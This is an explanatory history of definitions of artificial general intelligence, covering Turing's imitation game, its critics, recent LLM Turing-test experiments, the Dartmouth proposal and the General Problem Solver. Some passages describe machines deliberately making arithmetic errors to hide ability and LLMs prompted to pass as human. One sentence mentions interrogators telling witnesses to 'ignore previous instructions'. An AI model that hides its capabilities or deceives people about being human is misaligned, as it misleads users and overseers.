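# How definitions of artificial general intelligence changed, from Turing's 1950 paper to the 2023 proposals

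## What a definition of general AI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can handle a wide range of tasks to some stated standard. Researchers have proposed definitions since 1950 but have never agreed on the standard. Some require a machine to pass for a person in conversation, others require it to do most paid jobs, and a few require it to have a mind.

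*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of predictions about when AGI will arrive, traces much of the apparent disagreement over dates to differences in definition. A similar disagreement arose in 2023, when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that critics and supporters largely agreed about what GPT-4 had done. They disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, which more test results could not have settled.

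### Narrow and general AI

Narrow AI is built or trained for one task or a fixed set of tasks. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold only predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on how to define AGI, rated it above the world's top scientists at that task. AlphaFold therefore has very high performance (how well a system does a task) but almost no generality (the breadth of tasks it can do). ChatGPT is much more general. It translates letters, corrects computer programs, explains tax forms and works through proofs, though nobody built it specifically for any one of these tasks. Whether it performs well enough to count as AGI depends on the definition.

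ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train it first to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then to follow instructions and hold a conversation. An LLM can often do a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning.

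*What is AGI?*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a large bundle of narrow programs, the "Kludge AI", that is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Most people have much the same profile, so a list of scores isn't enough to distinguish the bundle from a person. According to MIRI, the bundle isn't general because it can't take on a more or less arbitrary new problem or apply what it learned in one field to another.

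### Five choices

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, separates dictionary definitions, which record how people already use a word, from working definitions, which propose how they should use it. Most definitions of AGI have been working definitions, so nobody can refute one by showing that it departs from common usage, but some are still better than others. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Wang asks that a working definition stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. These requirements conflict, and people who weigh them differently choose different definitions.

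Anyone who defines AGI has to settle five questions, openly or not:

1. Does the definition concern what the system does, or how it works inside?
2. Which tasks count?
3. Whom must the system match: an average person, a skilled adult, the best expert, every human, or no human at all?
4. Must the system have the skills already, or be able to learn them?
5. Is there a single threshold, or a scale?

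A capability criterion is a condition on what a system can do, regardless of how it works inside. A process criterion is a condition on how it works inside, such as using symbols, understanding or being conscious. Morris and colleagues favour capability criteria because researchers can measure what a machine does, and its effects on the world depend on that, whereas science has no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious. The case for process criteria starts from ordinary intuition. Wang notes that people usually don't call a program intelligent if it solves a puzzle by trying every possibility, even though it gets the right answer every time.

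There is a range of positions between the two kinds of criterion. Wang describes a person and a computer each by three sequences: percepts, internal states and actions. A brain simulation has to resemble the person in all three, while a convincing imitation has to match only the percepts and actions. A problem-solver needs only to give a similar solution to a similar problem at some moments. Other researchers want a similar function for turning a problem into a solution, as in reasoning or planning, even if the solutions differ. The most abstract version requires only a similar rule for turning a whole lifetime of percepts into a lifetime of actions, and the percepts and actions themselves may be quite unlike a human's. Wang concludes that these are different goals, so progress toward one need not be progress toward another.

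Nobody in the field proposes that a "general" system must be able to do all tasks. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field, finds three serious readings of the word: a system that can solve every problem humans can solve, one that can solve every problem a computer could solve in principle, and one that can at least try any problem it can represent. The first is the most common, but nobody can list every problem humans can solve, so a tester has to pick a sample, and that choice strongly affects the result.

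Physical work is the clearest example of something a definition has to include or exclude. In a 2024 Scientific American article, *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. This made AGI much easier to reach, and by Mitchell's account the definition changed because of trouble in robotics rather than a discovery about intelligence.

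Human performance is a harder standard to apply than it looks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools, and because no one has agreed on how to add up their abilities. This is true of the phrase alone, but it is less damaging to a definition that names its comparison group. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing uses people who are literate and fluent in English. The choice of group matters because a program with a few hundred words of Japanese would translate Japanese better than the median adult in the world, but far worse than the median translator. The result also depends on whether the people in the comparison may use software, including AI, which Morris and colleagues leave open.

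Defining human-level ability task by task may also set a standard that no individual human meets. MIRI considers a test in which a machine takes the vocational exams for a long list of jobs, and doubts that any single human could pass them all. A machine that matched the median professional in each of a hundred occupations would be human-level in every one of them, but would have a wider range of professional skills than any human has ever had.

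Some researchers would define intelligence without reference to humans. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some seventy definitions and drew such a definition from their common features. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that a definition focused exclusively on humanity cannot be called general, because human abilities are themselves specialised. Wang partly agrees, and thinks a definition should leave room for animal or alien intelligence. But the concept began as a description of people, and Wang thinks a definition that an ordinary person didn't meet would describe something else.

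MIRI's bundle of programs already showed why learning matters. Morris and colleagues argue from an engineering standpoint that a general system must be able to learn new skills, because developers cannot prepare it in advance for every use. But it is hard to say what counts as learning a skill. An LLM may manage a new task from three examples in the prompt, it may need fine-tuning, in which developers adjust its parameters with further training, or developers may have to retrain it from scratch. A person who takes a course is arguably doing something closer to fine-tuning than to learning from a prompt. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) criticizes definitions of this type for invoking learning without defining its mechanism. This criticism matters more than it used to, because a system can now learn quickly in one way and be unable to learn in another.

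A threshold suits anyone who needs a yes or a no, such as a forecaster or a lawyer drafting a contract, but it does not describe a system that is halfway there. Morris and colleagues prefer a scale, modeled on the numbered levels that the car industry uses for driving automation. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, had already noted that it may be fairly straightforward to say when a machine has reached human level, but much more controversial to measure partial progress. A scale also still needs a threshold for each level, and Morris and colleagues decline to specify what share of the tasks a system must pass to cross one.

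### What passing a test proves

Many proposals are operational definitions, which give a procedure that yields a verdict or a score. The logical terms "necessary" and "sufficient" are useful for judging them. A condition is necessary for something that can't be true without it, and sufficient for something it guarantees.

Suppose we want to know whether someone can drive safely. Being able to brake is necessary but not sufficient. Passing a driving test is, strictly, neither. A teenager who has driven farm trucks for years may be safe without having taken the test, and a nervous candidate may pass on a quiet, dry morning and then be dangerous on a motorway in the rain. Examiners accept a pass as good enough because driving skills tend to occur together in people, so someone who parks, signals and merges properly for half an hour can usually do the rest.

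That inference is much weaker for a machine. In May 2012, Google's self-driving Toyota Prius passed a test on open roads in Las Vegas, run by officials of the Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles. According to the driving log, which IEEE Spectrum obtained for *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*, Google had chosen the route and set limits on the road and weather conditions, and its engineers had to take control twice. Passing did not show how well the car would drive on other roads or in other weather. Mitchell similarly argues that an LLM with a good score on the bar exam or the SAT, the American college entrance test, may not be able to do what a person with that score could do.

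On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003), if passing a test is sufficient for general intelligence, then general intelligence is necessary for passing the test. So anyone who offers a test as sufficient assumes that no narrow system will ever pass it.

Some researchers once expected a machine that mastered chess to be close to general intelligence. MIRI recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. They added that there might be a trick to chess, as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg. MIRI also recalls that as late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good expected a grandmaster-strength program to bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Deep Blue later beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov,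 but could only play chess.

Necessary conditions fail in the opposite way, by excluding systems that should qualify. Turing saw this problem in his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. As Wang stresses, Turing offered success in the game as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. Morris and colleagues write that a tester can show a system is not an AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. But they also expect the pass mark to be somewhat below 100 per cent, because individual people's abilities are uneven too. If so, no single task is strictly necessary, and critics of AI systems often read too much into one failure.

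### Russell and Norvig's four kinds of AI

The best-known way of sorting definitions of AI comes from a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They sort definitions into four groups by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and whether they measure success by likeness to humans or by rationality, which roughly means doing the right thing given what one knows. Turing's test concerns acting humanly. Newell and Herbert Simon studied thinking humanly when they compared the reasoning steps of their General Problem Solver program with those of people working on the same problems. The tradition of formal logic concerns thinking rationally. Russell and Norvig prefer the fourth group, acting rationally, which means acting to get the best expected outcome.

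Russell and Norvig's distinction between thought and behaviour is the first of the five choices. Their distinction between human and rational covers part of the third, since it specifies whether people are the measure but not which people. Even this part matches only loosely, because "humanly" in their scheme means resembling a person. A program that multiplies twenty-digit numbers instantly doesn't resemble a person, though it easily meets the standard of doing at least as well as one. The scheme doesn't specify which tasks count, whether the system must be able to learn, or whether there is a threshold or a scale. It therefore can't separate general AI from narrow AI such as Deep Blue, which acted rationally but only within chess.

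### One goal under several names

In the 1950s and 1960s, "artificial intelligence" meant a machine broadly comparable with the human mind. After ambitious projects failed, most of the field turned to practical problems and single functions, and the term came to refer to that work. Researchers who kept the old aim needed new words for it. Some used "human-level AI" and others used "strong AI". The philosopher John Searle had used "strong AI" in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind, but Wang notes that later writers used it in another sense. "AGI" came into general use in the 2000s. Goertzel, who helped to spread the term, describes AGI researchers as pursuing the original goals of AI.

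The names differ slightly in meaning. "Human-level" suggests that ordinary AI is too weak, and "general" suggests that it is too specialised. But they have referred to much the same goal, and a history of only the term AGI would leave out the goal's first half-century. Turing published his test in 1950, before anyone had coined the term "artificial intelligence", and he started from the question of whether machines can think.

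## Turing's test: conversation in place of a definition

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing, a British mathematician working with an early computer at Manchester, wrote that an answer should begin by defining "machine" and "think", and that the natural way to do so is to look at how people use the words. But then a Gallup poll could settle whether machines think, which he found absurd. He offered no better definition and, in the same paragraph, replaced the question with a related one that an experiment could answer. Later in the paper he called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

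Turing was more careful about the word "machine", and allowed only digital computers to take part in the test. He argued that this ruled out very little, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any other machine that moves between distinct states. The remaining problem was mostly to find the right program.

### The imitation game

The game starts without a computer. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and must decide at the end which is the man. Everyone types, so the interrogator can't judge by voice. The man tries to cause a mistake. If asked about his hair, he might claim that it is shingled, with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing.

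Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as when a man and a woman played. Most later versions of the test drop this scoring rule. If interrogators misidentified the man in, say, 35 per cent of the original games, they would need to misidentify the machine in only 35 per cent of its games for it to match him. Modern experimenters usually compare the machine's result with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

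Turing left it unclear whom the machine should imitate. Taken literally, his description has the machine play the part of a man pretending to be a woman, and some scholars read the test that way. But later in the paper the other player is a man. Jack Copeland, in an introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted a machine to impersonate a woman. Copeland reads the man–woman game as a way to set the interrogator's error rate against which the machine is judged.

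### The forecast

Turing believed that by around 2000, people would be able to program a computer to play the game so well that an average interrogator, given five minutes to ask questions, would pick correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time. The computer would have a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits, or 125 megabytes, which is about half his estimate for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

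The interrogator in Turing's forecast has a 70 per cent chance of being right and so is wrong in 30 per cent of games, compared with 50 per cent for someone who guesses every time. A person who knew the answer in 40 per cent of games and guessed in the rest would do equally well. Turing was therefore predicting a machine that would fool people fairly often, although they could still tell it from a human more often than not.

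People have nonetheless since used the 30 per cent figure as a pass mark. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test after it fooled a third of the judges. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could excuse its odd English and gaps in its knowledge. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot says that the chatbot did not pass, despite newspaper reports that it had.

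### What a conversation can test

The interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess endgame, and he thought the method could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". This freedom makes the game a test of generality, because the machine's builders can't prepare it for one known task, as they could a chess program. In terms of the five choices, the test is a capability criterion that covers every task people can do by typing to each other, and the interrogator chooses which of those tasks to sample.

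In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks the witness to add 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing explains later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. So a machine sometimes has to hide what it can do to play well, which is odd for a test of ability.

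Because the conversation is typed, the test also excludes appearance and physical ability. Turing intended this, since he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions. Witnesses may brag about their strength, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. Some researchers have since wanted to test physical skill too. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review that compares brains with artificial neural networks, describes an "embodied Turing test" in which AI must deal with the physical world as skilfully as living creatures do.

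The five-minute limit excludes even more. An interrogator has no time to see whether the witness can debug a large program or run a shop for a month, or to teach it something and check days later whether it remembers. Mustafa Suleyman's later "modern Turing test" instead requires a machine to make money. A much longer conversation could cover some of these abilities, but it would be a different and far more expensive test.

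### Consciousness, originality and the child machine

Turing wrote that he had no very convincing positive arguments that a machine would succeed, so he spent nearly half the paper on objections. He discussed nine, the last of which was extrasensory perception, and proposed a "telepathy-proof room" to rule it out.

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it has written it. Turing replied that, taken strictly, this means the only way to be sure that anything thinks, including another person, is to be that thing. In practice people follow a polite convention that everyone thinks, and he saw no reason to ask more of a machine. He added that examiners already use something like his game in oral examinations, to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it parrot-fashion.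 In his example, the examiner asks a sonnet-writer whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The sonnet-writer replies that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty, but a weaker reason to trust the test. People follow the polite convention not only because they can converse, but also because they have similar brains and learned to talk about sadness in roughly the same way. A machine that learned from what people write about sadness could be fluent for another reason, and John Searle later argued that a machine could give the right answers without understanding them. Turing granted that consciousness is mysterious but denied that anyone had to solve the mystery before playing the imitation game.

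In 1842, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Turing answered this objection by saying that machines often surprised him. He argued that people who think machines can't do this assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. He expected critics to reply that any surprise came from a creative act of his own, and he didn't think his answer would silence them. He responded more fully by proposing a machine that learns.

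Turing calculated that about sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years might write the necessary program by hand, if none of their work had to be thrown away. It seemed better to him to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, so the starting program might be fairly simple. An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

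The teacher would train the machine partly through rewards and punishments. The machine's design would make it less likely to repeat whatever came just before a punishment and more likely to repeat whatever came just before a reward. But a pupil can learn very little from each reward or punishment, so the teacher would also need a language for giving instructions. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

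LLM developers do something similar. After training the network on text, they reward it for good answers, and they remain largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, as Turing expected of the teacher. That is a fair answer to Lovelace, since the developers didn't know how to order the model to produce any particular joke. But learning is part of Turing's plan for building the machine, not part of his test, because a machine built with every answer already fixed could win the game without learning anything.

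### What a pass would prove

Turing did not think a machine had to succeed at the imitation game to be thinking. He himself raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but do it so differently from a person that it loses the game. He called this objection very strong, but set it aside because it would not matter if some machine did play well.

It is less clear whether Turing thought passing the test was sufficient for thinking. Wang reads him as saying it was. Copeland says only that passing is "arguably" sufficient, and notes that Turing wrote of a criterion for thinking but never claimed to define thinking.

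Two years later Turing was more guarded. According to the Turing Archive's *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, the BBC broadcast a discussion between Turing, Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite on 14 and 23 January 1952. Turing suggested calling machines that pass the test "Grade A" machines, to avoid assuming that they think. He also replaced the single interrogator with a jury whose members must not be experts on machines. They question one witness at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man, and the machine has to fool a considerable proportion of the jury.

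A suspicious jury can call everyone a machine when it has no person alongside for comparison. In January 2000, judges at the Loebner Prize, an annual contest of this type, mistook people for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a person. Trusting jurors can make the opposite mistake.

In the broadcast, Newman said it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing replied that it would take at least a hundred years. Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum, uses this to correct the common belief that Turing expected a machine to pass around 2000. The two dates are compatible, because the prediction for 2000 was only that interrogators would be wrong 30 per cent of the time after five minutes, which is much easier to achieve than passing with no questions barred.

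Turing is probably best read as treating a pass as strong evidence of thinking, given the machines that anyone could actually build, but not as logically sufficient for it. The distinction matters for the objections that came later.

### A chatbot, a look-up table and a reaction-time test

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published the chatbot ELIZA in 1966. In its best-known form, it played a psychotherapist. The program searched for keywords in what the user typed and turned the user's phrases into questions. If a user mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about the family. Some users confided in ELIZA even though it did not understand what they typed, which suggests that people may be poor judges of whether a program has a mind.

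The best reply is that those users weren't trying to catch ELIZA out, whereas an interrogator in Turing's game is trying to catch the machine out and can compare it with a real person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen report that interrogators in a five-minute version of the game correctly picked the person over ELIZA 77 per cent of the time. So ELIZA failed, but not by a wide margin. Among interrogators recruited online, it won 27 per cent of games, close to the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast. Some of them chose it because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

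In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block raised an objection that holds even when the judges aren't gullible. He imagined a machine that stores every conversation that could take place in the time allowed, with a sensible reply for each turn. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had published the same idea in 1956. The number of such conversations is finite, so the machine could exist in principle. It would pass the test every time just by looking up replies.

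Copeland replies that this refutes the test only as a definition of thinking. If "thinking" meant passing the test, a pass would have to guarantee thinking in every possible world, including one with room for the table, but Turing needed that guarantee only in the actual world. The table would be too large to build here. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point in a question, four questions of twenty words each could be worded in 10^80 ways, about the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the table would need an entry for each. LLaMa-3.1-405B, a model that did well in Jones and Bergen's experiment, has 405 billion parameters, or about 6.5 × 10^12 binary digits at sixteen bits each. That is 6,500 times the storage in Turing's forecast, but far too little to hold the table.

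Block shows that behaviour alone can't define thinking. This should trouble people who want a process criterion more than those who want a capability criterion, because his imaginary lookup table would answer every question.

Robert French argued in 1990 that the test is too hard, and for the wrong reason. People recognise "butter" as a word slightly faster if they have just seen "bread". French thought a machine could reproduce thousands of such associations only if it had experienced the world as people do. An interrogator could measure the associations in a group of people the day before, then time the two witnesses' responses to identify the machine. Copeland objects that the rules allow questions but not timing equipment. That rules out the timed version, but French also proposed one without timing, in which the interrogator asks both witnesses to rate things, such as how well a made-up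 word would work as the name of a breakfast cereal.

A better reply is that Turing never said every thinking machine would pass, so he had already conceded French's main point, that an intelligent machine could fail because it hasn't lived a human life. French also predicted that only such a life could supply the associations, which now looks doubtful because much human experience is available as text. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective at exposing a model. But text may not supply everything. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, recall an earlier test among rock climbers in which an LLM got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

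### Language models take the test

In earlier three-party tests, interrogators had correctly identified older LLMs as machines more than 90 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen posted their results in March 2025 and published them in a journal in May 2026. They recruited 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator chatted with a human witness and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages per game.

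Every LLM received a prompt saying it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human. Some were also given the "persona" of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. A model's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human, so random guessing would give 50 per cent. The last column comes from a later study with a 15-minute limit.

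| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

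Turing's forecast came true here, about 25 years late. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were judged human more than 30 per cent of the time overall, though not among the undergraduates. With the persona, they also met the stricter modern standard, because interrogators could not reliably pick out the person.

GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games, more than the half expected of a machine that nobody could tell from a person. Interrogators evidently noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and the real people and took it as a sign of humanity. Jones and Bergen explain this by saying that the game measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which a real person may fit badly. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if somebody had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

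The persona is also the easiest thing to object to, because the researchers seem to have done part of the machine's work. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions of some kind. But Bergen concedes, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models may be better at appearing human than at working out how to do so.

A newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, seems to have managed both. Segersven and Henttonen ran a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026 and had the model write its own prompt, which called for hesitation, light sarcasm and no lists. They had predicted that Finns would beat chance, because Finnish is scarce in training data and its spoken form differs a lot from the written one. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, so the model passed.

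Colloquial Finnish misled the judges most. They cited it as a sign of a human 23 times and were right twice. But the sample had only 33 firm verdicts, so the result is still compatible with judges who are right nearly 70 per cent of the time, as Turing forecast. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was, which removed one possible clue.

Some formats favour the machines less. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 LLMs into group discussions where all the participants judged whether the others were human. People sometimes took the models for humans, but the human participants were still partly recognisable.

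### Why a pass was not proof of AGI

Most researchers did not conclude from these results that AGI had arrived, and the table supports that judgment. ELIZA and GPT-4o have almost the same win rate, even though GPT-4o can translate, write programs and explain tax law, while ELIZA can do little more than turn a sentence into a question. A test that scores them almost equally is not measuring generality. GPT-4.5's results support the same conclusion, because its win rate doubled when it was given a persona, even though its parameters stayed the same.

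Turing's argument for generality also assumed that interrogators would ask about many subjects, and mostly they didn't. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61 per cent of conversations included small talk and only 12 per cent tested knowledge or reasoning. The interrogators' approach was sensible, because computers are now good at sums and chess, so a correct answer is weak evidence of who is typing. Not knowing something was one of the better signs of a human. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, and their success reflects how companies train chatbots more than it reflects intelligence.

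Bergen now describes the test as increasingly a measure of humanlikeness. Segersven and Henttonen treat it as a measure of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, and they say the result depends partly on what the judges know about AI. If so, the same model could pass this year and fail in five years because people had learned what to look for.

The passes took more than a trick. Jones and Bergen point out that a machine with a win rate above 50 per cent has to seem more human than the person next to it most of the time, and slang alone won't achieve that. Holding a conversation on whatever a stranger brings up takes a broad command of language and everyday knowledge, which no program had before LLMs. The doubts about ELIZA and Block's table are decades older than the first pass, and five minutes of typing was always a short time to find out whether a machine can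 do most of what people do. Both points count against the suspicion, which some people hold, that researchers lost interest in the test because a machine had passed it.

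## Symbols, understanding and minds: definitions by inner workings

Turing's interrogator sees only what the machine types, but from 1955 to the 1980s, much of the argument about general intelligence concerned what happens inside the machine. The people who wrote the first AI programs thought intelligence came from manipulating symbols. The philosopher John Searle replied that a machine could manipulate symbols perfectly and still understand nothing.

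### The Dartmouth proposal

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group might make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer.

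All four are things a machine does, so the list is closer to a capability criterion than a process criterion. But it sets no standard of performance, and even a program that translates only ten words uses language in some sense. Elsewhere, the full typescript comes closer to a definition, describing the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human.

The conjecture suggested describing each feature of intelligence and then writing the description as a program. The applicants thought the main obstacle was their inability to write good enough programs, rather than the speed or memory of computers. They speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, but didn't commit the field to that idea. One of their seven topics was how to arrange artificial neurons to form concepts, and Marvin Minsky had already built a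 learning machine out of nerve nets.

LLMs now do much of what the applicants hoped for, though hardly in the way they expected. Developers can describe precisely how an LLM learns from text, but nobody has described how to be funny or how to summarise a contract with the same precision.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had already written a program that proved theorems in logic using shortcuts they found mostly by examining their own thinking. For their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), they asked college students to think aloud while solving logic problems and tried to make the program reproduce the students' steps.

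*A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) illustrates the program's main method, means–ends analysis, with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and wants is one of distance. A car changes distance, but it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the mechanics don't know that the parent needs one. That is a difference of communication, which a telephone can deal with.

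GPS worked on "objects", such as logical formulas, and "operators", the permitted ways of changing them. Its procedure was roughly this:

1. Compare the current object with the desired one and find the most important difference.
2. Find an operator that affects that kind of difference.
3. Apply the operator. If the object isn't in the right form for it, make reaching that form a new goal and go back to step 1 for that goal.
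4. Compare the result with the desired object, and repeat until no difference remains.

In one example, GPS had to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". It found that R was at the wrong end and swapped the two halves. Then it found an "if" where the goal had an "or". It rejected the first operator it tried, which would have required another change just as hard as the original. The next operator turned "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", and a last swap gave "Q or P". With the same method, GPS proved that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, using 33 goals and subgoals.

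Means–ends analysis looks only one step ahead, so the program could also plan. It dropped some details from a problem, such as the order of the symbols, solved the simpler version, and used that solution to guide its work on the full problem. In the published example, the first plan failed and the second succeeded.

Newell and colleagues called GPS "general" because its problem-solving method was separate from the subject matter, so the same method could serve for logic and trigonometry. But somebody still had to supply the objects, the operators and a ranking of the differences for each subject. In the nursery-school example, someone would have to specify beforehand that cars change distance and that batteries make cars work. A lot of the intelligence in solving a real problem goes into this preparation, so GPS had little generality despite its general method.

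GPS's creators were fairly open about this, writing that the program would need special tricks for each subject, such as reducing everything to sines and cosines, and new kinds of goal for chess. They had "some hope" that it might manage the common-sense thinking of daily life. By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had a version that could handle eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi, but most were still well-defined puzzles with a fixed set of moves.

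In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth applicants, gave two reasons why the program failed as a general problem solver. He argued that problems don't generally take the form of turning one expression into another, and that most of the knowledge people need to solve them isn't easy to write as rules for transforming expressions. If a parent's son doesn't want to go to nursery school, for example, it is hard to say what the operators are, or even what would count as the desired state.

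### Simon's forecasts

GPS encouraged very high expectations. According to O'Reilly's *GPS*, a chapter from a programming textbook, the program's inventors envisioned a single program that could solve any problem "given a suitable description". In a 1957 speech written with Newell, Simon said that there were already machines that think, learn and create. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes him as expecting the range of problems they could handle to become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This expectation is close to a definition of AGI that uses human thought as the measure of breadth.

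Simon went further in 1965 and predicted that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in a catalogue of AI forecasts, traces the sentence to his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. It counts the prediction as wrong because no machine in 1985 could do every kind of human work. Taken literally, the forecast includes plumbing and nursing, so the AI systems of 2026 don't fulfil it either.

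The two forecasts use different measures. A machine might handle every problem people have thought about and still be unable to fit a pipe. Simon doesn't seem to have worried about this difference, perhaps because he expected the same symbolic methods to work for both.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon turned the idea behind their programs into a general claim in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published the next year: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

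A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into larger structures called expressions. It also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the machine can use it to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. In a warehouse robot's program, for example, "BOX7" designates a particular box if the robot can use that label to find and move the box. An expression can also designate a process, and the machine interprets the expression by carrying the process out, as a computer does with a line of code.

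By "general intelligent action", Newell and Simon meant the same scope of intelligence as people show. In any real situation, the system can behave in a way that suits its ends and adapts to the demands of its environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity". They didn't say what the limits were, so their definition has the same problem as most later ones, which is that it sets a human standard without specifying how well a system must do to meet it.

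They used "necessary" to mean that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They used "sufficient" to mean that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system to be generally intelligent. Under this definition, a payroll computer has the right basic machinery but isn't intelligent because it isn't organised in the right way.

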